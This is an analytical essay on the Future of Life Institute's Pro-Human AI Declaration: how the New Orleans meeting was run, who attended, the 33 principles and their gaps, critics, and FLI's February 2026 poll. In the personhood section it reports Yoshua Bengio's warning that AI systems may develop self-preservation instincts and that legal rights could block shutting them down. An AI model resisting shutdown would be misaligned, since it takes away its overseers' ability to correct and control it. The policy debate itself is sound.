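FLI invited civil society organizations and nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, the director of its Futures Program, called the industry's exclusion "a very deliberate design choice". She told Nguyen that companies' views always ended up dominating other events on AI and society, "just by nature of their size and weight and funding capabilities." According to Nguyen, AI was disrupting all of the invited organizations, and they were tired of large technology companies dismissing their concerns.

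Her argument is reasonable, and FLI's experience with the Asilomar principles, which the companies could sign without giving anything up, supports it. But leaving the companies out also made agreement easier because nobody in the room would have to comply, and it removed the people most likely to object that a principle was unworkable. For instance, the declaration requires chatbots to pass tests for "increased suicidal ideation" before release. An engineer might have asked what such a test would look like and what score would count as a pass.

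Javorsky's point about size and funding applies to FLI too. It had more money than most of its guests, had given grants to some of them, and sent a dozen of its own staff. Without the companies there, FLI had the most resources of any participant and the clearest idea of what it wanted.

The exclusion applied only to this meeting. An adviser on religious freedom at Microsoft had sat beside Tegmark and Moore on the panel in May 2025, and in 2026 Boyd attended a gathering of faith leaders at Anthropic. He told Camosy that the senior employees there listened earnestly to criticism and "even prayed with us", though he also called their company a major part of a "sinful social structure". The event page lists the chief executives of two small AI firms, so it would be more accurate to say that FLI excluded the large developers.

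FLI also did not tell the guests who else was coming, so they found out only when they walked into the room. Nguyen gives no reason for this, but a progressive organizer who heard in advance that someone from *War Room* would be there might have stayed home, or come under pressure from colleagues to do so. The secrecy also meant that guests could not ask their members or boards beforehand whether to meet with those particular people.

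The meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else attended. A conservative could concede a point to a union official without being publicly named for it. The rule also keeps outsiders from checking how the agreement came about, and most of what is publicly known about the discussions comes from people who liked the outcome.

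An outside firm, Worldview Studio, helped to run the event, so FLI's staff did not have to chair every argument about a text their employer wanted passed. Six of the firm's people were on site or listed on the event page. FLI still set the terms through Aguirre's opening talk and the preamble, which it wrote.

### Who was in the room

Although FLI told reporters the guest list was private, a May 2026 version of the event page lists 100 people, many with biographies they evidently wrote themselves. Twelve are FLI employees and six are from Worldview Studio, which leaves 82 outside guests. The list is alphabetical and stops early in the letter T, so it is probably incomplete. Tegmark is missing, and so is Richardson, who wrote the fullest account of the sessions. A few more names from the end of the alphabet would bring the number of outside guests close to the 90 or so that Nguyen reports.

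The largest group, more than 20 of the 82 guests, came from AI safety and AI policy organizations. These ranged from research institutes to protest groups that want to halt frontier AI development. About 15 guests came from progressive, civil-liberties, privacy and technology-accountability organizations, including Alan Minsky, who heads the Progressive Democrats of America and later spoke to Nguyen. Seven came from religious bodies: three from Latter-day Saint groups, two from Jewish groups, one from an interfaith group and one from a Christian congregation. Four came from parents' groups and three from youth organizations. Most of the others worked for foundations, universities, think tanks or film companies. Mike Kubzansky, who signed the declaration, runs the Omidyar Network, a philanthropy established by the founder of eBay.

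Only four guests came from recognizably conservative institutions: Allen of *War Room* (listed on the page as "JOEBOT Allen"), an editor of a policy journal, and two people from one think tank. One guest on the list, from the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, represented organized labor.

Nguyen wrote of church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to labor union representatives. That may well have happened, but there were fewer of each than her description suggests. The missing names could change the balance a little, but the meeting was mainly a gathering of nonprofits that already worked on AI or technology, with smaller numbers from the right, the churches and the unions. The declaration became known for its breadth, which owes at least as much to people who were not on the list, such as Bannon and Weingarten, as to those who were.

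### Two days of discussion

According to the G20 Interfaith Forum, Aguirre opened by telling the guests that 95% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted AI regulated. Tegmark had attributed a similar figure to FLI's October poll, but the poll did not support it. Aguirre then said the industry was in a "race to replace" first people's attention and relationships, then their work, and finally their power. He wanted the meeting to propose an alternative as well as complain.

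The participants discussed three questions:

- Will AI concentrate or distribute wealth and power?
- Will it improve or erode human dignity and the human experience?
- Will it improve or erode personal agency, freedom and privacy?

These match the second, third and fourth themes of the declaration, in the same order. The first theme, human control, had been FLI's subject for years and was the main point of Aguirre's talk. So the guests could shape what went into the text, but the outline closely followed FLI's agenda.

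The discussions covered more than the published principles do. In the session on wealth and power, participants argued that AI was drawing investment away from other fields such as biotechnology, and that the country needed to revive manufacturing. They also wanted stronger unions and community organizations to balance the companies. None of this is in the principles, which never mention unions. In the session on freedom, participants compared the large platforms to medieval manor houses and called for a digital Magna Carta. The principles kept more modest ideas from that session, mainly rights over personal data and protection against systems that exploit people's emotions.

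The second session had a clearer influence on the declaration, which rules out legal personhood for AI. Participants worried that some chatbots were gaining legal protection for their speech, and that this blurred the line between persons and machines. They also based human personhood on vulnerability, relationships and love, not on reason alone, which gave religious guests an answer to the possibility that machines would one day reason better than people.

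Allen told Nguyen that he was surprised by how quickly people agreed, although the political tension never quite disappeared. One point of agreement he cited was that AI alone should not run lethal autonomous weapons. The 33 principles don't include this, and the only weapons they mention are weapons of mass destruction. Either the guests agreed on points that never went into the declaration, or this one was cut during editing. Allen also had a warning for FLI, which had planned the event carefully. He said he told the group that "no one is going to engineer a pro-human movement" and that it could only be inspired.

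### What the 94% figure measures

According to Nguyen, 94% of attendees approved the declaration's least popular position. Among 90 people, that would mean about five did not approve. She does not explain how FLI took the vote, whether its staff took part, or what happened to proposals with less support.

Staff votes would have made little difference. If all 100 people on the event page voted and the 18 from FLI and Worldview Studio approved everything, six opponents would all have been among the 82 guests, and 93% of the guests would still have approved.

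The selection of principles could matter more. At Asilomar, FLI kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. If it used a similar cut-off in New Orleans, even the least popular principle was guaranteed a high score, because contentious ones had already been dropped. The 94% would then reflect how well the group had filtered its list, and would be little evidence of how much its members agreed on AI in general.

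A bigger difficulty is that some camps were too small for an overall percentage to show agreement between them. All four guests from conservative institutions could have rejected a principle and it would still have passed with 95%. The one labor representative could have rejected every principle without noticeably changing the totals. Nothing suggests that this happened, and Allen's account is evidence against it, but FLI would have to publish the votes by group to show that the camps agreed.

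FLI had also chosen the guests, and people who accept an invitation to a meeting called "Keep the Future Human" are unlikely to favor replacing humans. The figure therefore doesn't measure opinion among the wider public, or even among members of the organizations present. The guests voted as individuals, and several of their organizations did not later sign. Javorsky conceded part of this when she told Nguyen that civil society groups gathered in a room may only think they are representative: "You have to actually validate those with real people." According to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), FLI polled voters on 19-20 February. That was about three weeks after the meeting, so the poll could not have influenced the guests' votes.

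### The draft and the published text

The event page has a draft of the declaration that is almost identical to the published version. FLI only capitalized some headings, removed a stray comma and deleted a duplicate principle. The draft lists "Capability Honesty", which requires companies to describe their systems accurately, under both the first and fifth themes. It therefore has 34 entries instead of 33, which may be why AFP reported 34 principles.

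Very little changed after the draft on the page, so the "finalizing" that Hardin mentions may have been little more than proofreading. But FLI may have updated the page during or after the meeting, so it isn't proof that the guests approved FLI's draft unchanged. The preamble on the page already describes "a remarkably broad coalition" that rejects the race to replace, so FLI either wrote that sentence before the coalition had ratified anything or added it later.

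At least one principle, "No Superintelligence Race," predated the meeting. It repeats the October 2025 statement almost word for word, so everyone who had signed that statement had already accepted one of the declaration's most far-reaching demands.

Both the draft and the PDF attribute the preamble to FLI alone. It contains the most combative language in the document, including the phrase "race to replace" and the claim that an "influential fringe" wants to alter or replace humanity. The PDF links to *The Merge*, an essay by Sam Altman of OpenAI about humans merging with machines, presumably as an example. The sentence after the preamble states that the signatories "agree with the spirit of the following principles". Read strictly, it does not commit them to the preamble or to the exact wording of the principles.

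That sentence made the text easier to ratify, since a guest who disliked some of the wording could still approve of the spirit. It was in the draft and the PDF, but by December 2026 the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* had nothing between the preamble and the first principle. The page also had a form where more organizations and prominent individuals could endorse the text.

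## What the 33 principles demand and what they leave undecided

A lawmaker could turn some of the principles into a bill fairly quickly, but others contain almost no detail to draft from. One way to separate them is by whether a judge or an inspector, given a few definitions, could tell if a company had complied. An inspector could check whether an AI system has an off-switch, for example, but not whether a company has given enough priority to "creating authentic value". By that test, 18 of the 33 principles are concrete demands and 15 are broad aims, though several could be classed as either.

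| Theme | Concrete demands | Broad aims |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping Humans in Charge | No Superintelligence Race; Off-Switch; No Reckless Architectures; Independent Oversight; Capability Honesty | Human Control Is Non-Negotiable; Meaningful Human Control |
| Avoiding Concentration of Power | No Corporate Welfare | No AI Monopolies; Shared Prosperity; Genuine Value Creation; Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions; Avoid Societal Lock-In |
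| Protecting the Human Experience | Child Protection; Pre-Deployment Safety Testing; Bot-or-Not Labeling; No Deceptive Identity | Defense of Family and Community Bonds; Right to Grow; No Behavioral Addiction |
| Human Agency and Liberty | No AI Personhood; Data Rights and Privacy; Psychological Privacy | Trustworthiness; Liberty; Avoiding Enfeeblement |
| Responsibility and Accountability for AI Companies | No Liability Shield; Developer Liability; Personal Liability; Failure Transparency; AI Loyalty | Independent Safety Standards; No Regulatory Capture |

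The economic theme has by far the fewest concrete demands and the loosest wording, and the coalition's members have fought each other over economic policy for decades. Its one checkable principle, "No Corporate Welfare", rules out bailouts for AI corporations and exemptions from regulatory oversight. On monopolies, the text does not specify whether to break up large companies or only watch their mergers more closely.

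The table follows FLI's count of 33. The 34 in Dawn may come from the duplicate entry in the New Orleans draft.

### Gaps in the concrete demands

Even the concrete principles would need a good deal of work to become law. One requires that "human operators" be able to shut a powerful system down. A company can easily add an off-switch to a model it runs in its own data centers. If a developer lets anyone download the model, however, each user runs a separate copy that the developer cannot stop. Giving each user a switch might satisfy the principle, but the declaration never mentions downloadable models.

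The testing principle compares chatbots to drugs. A drug stays the same after a regulator approves it, but companies keep changing their chatbots, and the declaration does not specify whether each update needs a new test. The labeling rule covers AI-generated content that people could "reasonably" mistake for human work. It clearly applies to an article written entirely by a machine, but it might not apply to a letter that a person wrote and a chatbot polished.

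The principle on criminal penalties would apply to executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted systems" or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. No principle lists the prohibited systems, although the "Child Protection" principle suggests that they include products that exploit children's emotional attachment. The text also leaves open whether prosecutors would have to prove that the executive knew of the danger. American law requires proof of knowledge or intent for most serious crimes, but under the federal food and drug law an executive can be convicted of a misdemeanor for failing to prevent a violation, even an unknown one.

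Two principles on professional work are hard to combine. "AI Loyalty" allows for AI performing functions in medicine, law, finance and therapy, and requires it to meet the duties that professionals owe their clients. "No Deceptive Identity" requires AI to identify itself as "not a professional". A therapy chatbot would therefore have a therapist's legal duties while telling patients that it isn't a therapist. The preamble also lists the replacement of human counselors among the harms of the race to replace. A parents' group could use the preamble to argue for banning therapy chatbots, while a company that wants them licensed could cite "AI Loyalty".

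Scholars have found that existing laws requiring a person to approve a machine's decisions do not ensure that the person understands them, and the declaration's clauses on human control have the same weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* reports the warning that such rules may reduce people to "mere rubber stampers" of decisions they cannot evaluate. The principle "Meaningful Human Control" partly addresses this by requiring that people have the "capacity" as well as the authority to understand and override AI systems. A hospital, for example, would have to give its doctors enough time and information to disagree with the machine, but a legislature or a court would have to decide how much is enough.

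### No Superintelligence Race

Like FLI's October 2025 statement, this clause would ban the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" on its safety and "strong public buy-in". The statement, as quoted by Bloomberg Government, required a consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". The declaration changes this, quite possibly by accident, to "can be done", which is an easier condition to meet. Scientists might agree that a careful laboratory can build such a system safely but doubt that the laboratories now racing each other will do so.

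The clause sets no thresholds for "broad" or "strong", so very different laws could satisfy it. Congress could let a laboratory go ahead once a scientific panel had approved its safety plan and a national poll had shown majority support. AI researchers such as Stuart Russell, who described the October text as a safety requirement and not a ban in the usual sense, could accept that law. Congress could instead prohibit superintelligence indefinitely and allow a future Congress to lift the ban only by a two-thirds vote, after nearly all the relevant scientists had agreed. That law would better suit those in the faith camp who share Johnnie Moore's view that building such machines is immoral.

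The declaration doesn't define superintelligence either, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Mustafa Suleyman signed it, although Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported in November that he would lead a new superintelligence team at Microsoft. On the company's website, Suleyman defines the team's goal as advanced AI "designed to remain controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". He presumably sees no conflict between that project and the declaration, since both call for controllable AI. But the clause prohibits development until scientists and the public agree, whatever the developer's intentions. His team complies only if it is building something short of superintelligence in FLI's sense, or has not really started.

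### Shared Prosperity

One principle reads in full: "The benefits and economic prosperity created by AI should be shared broadly." A bank that wants to replace its call-center staff with AI could not tell from this whether it is allowed to.

One policy that fits would let the bank go ahead, tax its extra profits and use the money to pay every citizen a guaranteed income. Progressive groups that work on poverty would like this. The Economic Security Project endorsed the declaration, and Teri Olle of that group attended the New Orleans meeting. Her biography on the event page of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* describes her work for "direct cash such as guaranteed income and tax credits".

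Labor would be more likely to want a law barring the bank from dismissing the staff without their union's consent. In a statement below the principles on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute calls work "an essential element of human dignity" and wants technology that does not displace workers. A monthly check would not restore the dignity that, in the institute's view, the call-center staff would lose with their jobs. Many progressives support both unions and cash payments, but a legislature would still have to decide whether to allow the dismissals, which help pay for the checks under the first policy, or ban them unless the union consents.

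A conservative could oppose new taxes and strong unions and still accept the principle, arguing that cheaper goods and faster growth spread the benefits widely enough. AI companies promise much the same thing. In 2017 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed an Asilomar principle with the same title, which did not oblige them to share anything in particular.

### Liberty

The principle that "AI must not curtail individual liberty, freedom of speech, religious practice, or association" resembles the First Amendment, which restrains the government. But the principle names only AI, so the duty might fall on a police force that uses face recognition, a company that runs a social network, or both.

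Social networks use AI to decide which posts to remove or hide. Conservatives who think those systems silence them could cite the clause to support a law forbidding networks to remove lawful political posts. Mike Davis, who fought the Senate moratorium with Bannon, has complained of companies that "cancel conservatives". On the other side, the campaign group Ekō, whose director attended the New Orleans meeting, runs a public petition for the declaration. The petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, blames large technology companies for "industrial-scale disinformation" and "algorithmically driven hate". Progressives who share those concerns might want a law requiring networks to remove hateful posts, because harassment curtails its targets' speech by driving them out of public debate. A network could not obey both laws if a post was lawful, political and hateful.

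Florida has already had a dispute of this kind over companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners. Governor Ron DeSantis backed a bill that would require a parent's permission for children to have accounts with them. The state senate passed it, but the speaker of the house, Daniel Perez, said the house would not vote on it. Spitfire News reports that members of Humans First, the advocacy group where Joe Allen works, went to Perez's office to demand that he pass it. The bill's opponents include people who object to age-verification software and digital IDs.

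Their objection has some force under the Liberty clause. To keep children out, a company must find out which users are children, so adults may also have to prove their age and give up their anonymity. Some age checks use AI to estimate age from a photograph, and in those cases AI itself would be curtailing liberty. Humans First could answer that the clause restrains machines and leaves parents free to set rules, and that the "Child Protection" principle supports its position. The declaration does not rank its principles, so quoting it would not settle the dispute.

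Opponents of the coalition also appeal to free speech. NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reports that David Sacks, a chief designer of the White House's AI policy, called Humans First "a censorship power play" while the group held a public meeting in a New York church.

### No AI Personhood

Legal personhood allows an entity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Corporations have it without being thought to have feelings. A being has moral standing, by contrast, if its welfare matters for its own sake, as most people think a dog's does. The clause covers both ideas. It says that AI systems "must not be granted legal personhood" and that developers should not design them "such that they deserve personhood". The first requirement has the stronger verb, "must", although if developers followed the second, no AI system would deserve the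 personhood that the first denies it.

The difficult case is a company that still builds a system that can suffer, perhaps by accident. Lawmakers could let the company copy, alter or delete the system like any other software, or they could pass a welfare law modeled on animal cruelty laws, which protect dogs without making them legal persons. Both policies fit the first half of the clause because neither grants personhood. Religious conservatives who regard machines as mere artifacts would probably prefer to treat the system like other software, since a welfare law would be a step toward treating a machine as a person.

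Some people in the AI safety camp would want the welfare law. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was on the guest list for New Orleans. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* quotes him as writing that if people make sentient machines, "they deserve rights", and that the danger of superintelligence is "not an excuse to abuse them". Soares could agree, without contradicting himself, that nobody should build such machines. He would have more trouble with permanently denying legal personhood to an existing machine if he thought it deserved that status.

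*The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a forum post, criticizes the clause most directly. Its author guesses that FLI wanted to stop companies from shifting blame onto their machines and to stop AI from concentrating power. The author argues that neither goal requires a ban on personhood, because existing liability and antitrust law could handle both if AI systems operated within suitable legal structures. The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib propose one such structure, the "Algorithmic Corporation". They think the hardest question after an accident will be which AI agent caused it, and their framework is meant to make agents identifiable and accountable. It might help with the declaration's principle of "Failure Transparency". But a corporation is a legal person, so a strict reader of the clause could object to the proposal.

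The post does not oppose a ban on creating sentient machines, but it argues that the restrictions on human cloning and genome editing offer a better case for one: the beings concerned cannot speak for themselves, competitors push each other forward, and large-scale mistakes are irreversible. It says an international process should make that decision, not "a bunch of Westerners in New Orleans". It also warns that sentience might emerge from current or future designs without anyone intending it.

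Yoshua Bengio, one of the declaration's best-known endorsers, warned that legal rights might prevent people from shutting down AI systems that may already be developing instincts for self-preservation, according to *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution*. His argument does not depend on whether machines can feel. It is a serious argument against giving an AI system a right to go on existing, but a weaker one against other protections, since the law can forbid people to torture an animal and still let them put it down. Bengio's position also sounds more provisional than the personhood clause, which, unlike the ban on superintelligence, has no conditions under which it would end. He told a World Economic Forum podcast that he was "not convinced" AI systems should get moral or legal rights, and that people needed to understand the question very well before going further.

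Others worry less about shutdown than about what rights for machines would do to human rights. In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, the legal scholar Raffael Fasel accepts that this fear is justified and traces the main threat to the common practice of basing a robot's rights on its individual characteristics. If rights depended on intelligence, for example, a very intelligent machine might seem to deserve more of them than a person with a severe mental disability. The guests in New Orleans had a similar concern when they based personhood on vulnerability, relationships and love as well as reason. But a machine that could suffer would be vulnerable, so their criteria do not exclude it as firmly as they may have hoped.

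FLI's best reply is in the second half of the clause. *AI rights will divide us* describes the danger of denying rights to sentient AI indefinitely, which could cause immense suffering. The opposite danger is giving rights to machines that feel nothing, at people's expense. Society avoids both if nobody builds a system that might deserve personhood. But developers would have to know which designs to avoid, and researchers do not agree on how to detect consciousness in a machine. Max Tegmark has argued in a public debate that machine consciousness should be a testable scientific question. The declaration would be stronger if it called for tests of consciousness, as it does for suicide risk.

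### What agreement with the "spirit" commits a signer to

In FLI's PDF of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, meaning their purpose as opposed to their exact wording. The spirit of "Developer Liability" is that AI companies should pay for the harm their defective products do. Someone can agree with that and still oppose a particular bill, or think the clause on time limits for lawsuits goes too far. Anthony Aguirre, quoted by Hardin, called the declaration "a North Star" for the movement, which also suggests a direction more than a set of instructions.

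The wording still rules out some positions. An endorser would clearly contradict it by lobbying to exempt AI developers from all lawsuits, or by defending chatbots designed to make children emotionally dependent.

The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* leaves out the PDF's "spirit" sentence and FLI's name under the preamble, and invites people to "join in endorsing this declaration". Taken literally, anyone who signs there endorses the whole document, including the preamble's claim about an "influential fringe", while those who signed the PDF agreed to less. The site lists all endorsers together. The omission may only be page design, but it would matter if FLI told a senator that 313 organizations want criminal penalties for executives, because some of them may have agreed only that executives should answer for grave harm in some way.

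The AFL-CIO Tech Institute kept to the narrower commitment in its own statement, saying that it "supports the spirit of the Principles" and affirming the five themes by name. Members of the public who sign through Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) endorse only the five headings, with a link to the full text. Ekō also changed "Avoiding Concentration of Power" to "No Concentration of Power", which is a much stronger demand. A signature on that petition is therefore weak evidence of support for an off-switch or a ban on superintelligence.

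### What the text leaves out

The principles require independent oversight with real authority to prohibit a system, but they do not name the overseer. It could be a new federal agency, the existing consumer regulators, the states or a licensed private auditor. Conservatives who distrust Washington and progressives who want a strong regulator can each imagine the overseer they prefer. The text also takes no position on federal preemption, even though many of these groups had fought on the same side of it in 2025. The "No Corporate Welfare" principle comes closest to taking one, since a law that blocked state rules without replacing them would arguably exempt AI corporations from oversight, though a law that replaced them with strict federal rules would not.

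Autonomous weapons are a more surprising omission, since Allen recalled that the guests in New Orleans had quickly agreed to limit them. The general clauses on human control do not require a person to approve each strike. "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable" lets people choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", which would allow a commander to let a drone select its own targets. "Meaningful Human Control" would require only that someone could override the drone.

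Nguyen reports that less than a week before the declaration came out, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon about letting its AI run lethal weapons without human supervision. FLI has campaigned against such weapons for years, so it probably did not forget them. Some participants may not have wanted to limit the armed forces in a document about companies and families, but this is a guess.

The principles also omit several of labor's main demands, which the AFL-CIO Tech Institute sets out in its statement: more opportunities for collective bargaining, copyright protection, and a voice for workers in AI research and development. "Data Rights and Privacy" would let people delete their personal data from AI training sets, but this would not cover a novelist's published book, which is not personal data. The institute also goes further than the principles by rejecting the idea that AI adoption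 is inevitable.

No principle mentions discrimination either, a central concern of civil-rights groups that want to stop biased software from deciding who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. One of those groups, the American Civil Liberties Union, sent its head of analytics to New Orleans. "Trustworthiness" might cover biased software, and so might "Developer Liability" if a court treated bias as a defect.

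The principles do not mention data centers, the large buildings full of computers that AI runs on. In May 2026 Democracy Now! described "growing community resistance" to data centers, and NBC News found neighbors at the Humans First meeting who wondered whether the centers would raise electricity prices. For many Americans, data centers are the part of the AI industry closest to home. They could also divide the coalition, because construction unions often want the building work that local opponents are trying to stop.

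The declaration does not mention China or any other country. The preamble lists national security among the things at risk, but the superintelligence clause does not specify whether the prohibition would be American or worldwide. An endorser could want the United States to stop first and negotiate afterward, or could insist on a treaty with inspections before any American laboratory stopped. Protest groups would be more likely to take the first position, and former national security officials the second.

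### Objections from defenders of faster development

The Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group that favors faster AI development, disputes the coalition's use of the word "pro-human". *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*, by its senior fellow Neil Siefring, argues that the most pro-human societies have been those that adopted new tools, such as the printing press, electricity, antibiotics and the internet, and governed them wisely. Siefring writes that AI already helps doctors detect disease earlier, and that AI tutors could give children in struggling schools the individual help that used to be a luxury. He criticizes the groups that have begun to call themselves pro-human, though he does not name the declaration.

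Much of Siefring's essay is compatible with the declaration. The preamble welcomes AI tools that "amplify rather than diminish human potential", and Tegmark told AFP that AI offers "incredible opportunities". No principle prohibits software that reads medical scans. Siefring wants AI tutors to complement teachers, not replace them, a position Randi Weingarten could endorse.

Siefring and the declaration differ on what a developer must show before releasing a product. Siefring accepts safeguards where risks are "credible and serious" but warns that precaution can become paralysis. The declaration requires chatbots to pass safety tests first. Delay can also harm people, such as a rural patient who would have benefited from a system still waiting for approval. The declaration does not deal with this problem well, because its comparison with drugs is incomplete. Drug regulators weigh a medicine's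 benefits against its side effects, and will approve a dangerous one if it treats a worse disease, but the testing principle lists only harms. Nobody has written the standard that would determine whether a chatbot passes if it comforted thousands of lonely people but made a few of them worse.

Siefring's example of antibiotics supports his side less clearly than he assumes. In 1937 a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, killed about 100 Americans because the manufacturer had dissolved it in a poisonous solvent without testing the mixture. Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to show a drug was safe before selling it, and penicillin reached American patients under that law.

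He also argues that conflicting state rules slow down useful products and favor large companies with the resources to comply. The complaint about state rules applies to coalition members who defended state laws, but not to the declaration, since Congress could put all 33 principles into one national statute. His point about large companies is stronger. Testing, audits and lawsuits cost a small firm relatively more than Google, so the accountability principles could strengthen the monopolies that the second theme opposes. The declaration does not exempt small firms. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on giving people more control over their data, acknowledged part of the problem when it endorsed the declaration. It warned, in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published beside its name, that the provisions on liability and on competition "will need elaboration".

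The last objection is that restraint at home would help China. Siefring expects a country that falls behind to lose good jobs and influence over global standards. This objection is not very persuasive against most of the principles, because labeling bots or protecting children from manipulative chatbots has little effect on who builds the most capable model. It is much stronger against the superintelligence clause, which would stop American laboratories outright. Supporters can reply that no country gains by being first to build a machine it cannot control. How persuasive that reply is depends on how likely one thinks the builders are to lose control. People who think the control problem is nearly solved will see a ban without China as giving Beijing an advantage, and the clause does not assure them that China would have to stop too.

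## The February 2026 poll and the advertising campaign

FLI polled voters on the 33 principles after the coalition had ratified them, so it could use the poll to test the wording but not to change it. FLI worked with the polling firm Tavern Research, Nguyen reports, and surveyed 1,004 likely US voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026. The questionnaire listed the "Capability Honesty" principle twice, as the New Orleans draft had, so respondents rated 34 statements.

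The respondents came from web panels, whose members have signed up to take surveys. The pollsters weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and adjusted for attention checks, which included questions about fictional politicians. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), which contains the questions and the overall results, shows that 50% of those who voted in 2024 had chosen Trump and 48% Kamala Harris. The margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size, so the weighted results are only about as precise as a random sample of 435 people. That is enough to establish an 80% majority, but not to rank principles two or three points apart.

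In six of the questions, respondents chose between Statement A, a summary of FLI's position, and Statement B, an argument for faster development with fewer rules.

| Subject of the pair | Chose FLI's statement | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall approach to AI | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Human control | 77% | 11% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 69% | 16% | 15% |
| Relationships and children | 73% | 15% | 11% |
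| Freedom and personal data | 73% | 13% | 14% |
| Responsibility for harm | 72% | 15% | 13% |

On the overall approach, 89% of Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters chose FLI's statement, while 14% of Trump voters chose the alternative. FLI gives no percentages by vote for the other questions, but it states that Trump voters also favored its positions "by large margins" and that neither group gave a majority to fast development with minimal regulation. Based on the totals, if about nine in ten Harris voters chose FLI's statement on concentration of power, then roughly half of Trump voters did too, well below the 73% who chose its statement on the overall approach.

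### Three ways of ranking the principles

FLI and the press named different principles as the most and least popular because they used different poll questions. Nguyen took her figures from the paired statements. Her "best-performing principle", with 80%, is a summary of the whole declaration. The worst-performing, with 69%, is the statement on concentration of power, which combines several principles.

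Respondents also rated each principle separately, and "Meaningful Human Control" had the highest agreement, at 85%. Yet Hardin ranked the principle that humanity must remain in control of AI first, at 83%, and protecting children from emotional exploitation second, at 77%. Several other principles had more than 77% agreement.

Hardin's order matches the results of a third exercise, in which respondents saw two principles and picked the one they supported more. The scores average 50%, so each is almost certainly the percentage of match-ups that the principle won. The press release ranked the principles by these choices and printed the agreement rates beside them.

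| Principle | Agreed with it | Chose it over another principle |
|---|---|---|
| Human Control Is Non-Negotiable | 83% | 70% |
| Child Protection | 77% | 69% |
| Meaningful Human Control | 85% | 66% |
| Off-Switch | 83% | 60% |
| No AI Personhood | 70% | 48% |
| No Superintelligence Race | 69% | 43% |
| No AI Monopolies | 69% | 33% |
| Shared Prosperity | 67% | 33% |
| Democratic Authority Over Major Transitions | 66% | 30% |

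The match-ups are a better guide to priorities than approval ratings, because respondents had to choose between principles. All six principles on concentration of power lost more than half of their match-ups. Most voters agreed with these principles but cared more about keeping control of AI and protecting children. This is awkward for the unions and progressive groups, whose main concerns are economic.

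Support for the conditional ban on superintelligence is also weaker than FLI's headline figure suggests. In the separate ratings, 69% agreed with the ban and 9% disagreed. But 24% were unsure, and only 45% agreed strongly, compared with 69% for the off-switch. In the match-ups, 24 of the other 32 principles did better. The question did not define superintelligence, so some people probably approved of caution in general.

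The duplicate principle is an accidental test of the poll's reliability. The same people rated the same sentence on honesty twice, and agreement fell from 83% to 76%. Sampling error cannot explain the drop, because the respondents were the same both times. The share who strongly disagreed rose from 1% to 8%, and similar shares strongly disagreed with most of the later principles, including the one against exploiting children. Some respondents were probably tired and had stopped reading, since it is hard to believe that one voter in twelve wants companies to exploit children. If so, the poll understates support for the later principles, and human control scored high partly because it was at the top of the list.

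### Whether the wording favored FLI

Statement A in the overall pair begins by saying that AI should "serve people, not replace them". People would keep real control of powerful systems, and society would stop AI from concentrating power and protect children, families and relationships from manipulation. People would have strong privacy rights, and companies would answer for the harm their systems cause.

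Under Statement B, AI would advance quickly, with freedom to build and deploy powerful systems. Its rationale is that heavy rules slow innovation, protect established companies and reduce AI's benefits. Safety would come mainly from engineering, real-world testing and rapid improvement. Markets would determine what works, and the government would keep barriers low and liability narrow.

This wording clearly favors FLI. Statement A offers protection for children with no stated drawback, while Statement B pairs narrow liability with unspecified "benefits". A capable advocate of faster development would have mentioned earlier cancer diagnosis, cheap tutoring or competition with China. Voters who wanted both rapid progress and strict protection for children had to choose between them. FLI's statements also use everyday words, while the opposing ones include industry terms such as "incumbents",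 "safe harbors" and "inference". FLI's position is always Statement A, and the published questionnaire does not mention rotating the order.

The pair of statements on relationships is worded more fairly. Only 15% chose its Statement B, which says that many people benefit from an AI tutor, coach or companion and that clear labels are acceptable. FLI would therefore probably have found majorities without slanted wording, though smaller ones. Polls by organizations with no stake in the declaration are better evidence.

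### Independent polls on safety and its costs

In an earlier Fox News poll, from December 2025, eight in ten registered voters favored careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten favored rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025). This is close to FLI's result, although voters could choose the careful option without accepting the loss of the lead.

Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority in an April 2026 survey wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a September survey by Politico's pollsters saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but Americans were split on whether to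 slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

Support is much more solid when the only stated drawback is delay. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Asked about the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. But 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes it is unclear how people would rank that against safety.

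FLI did not ask poll respondents about this conflict, so the 69% support for the superintelligence clause does not show support for an American ban that China ignores.

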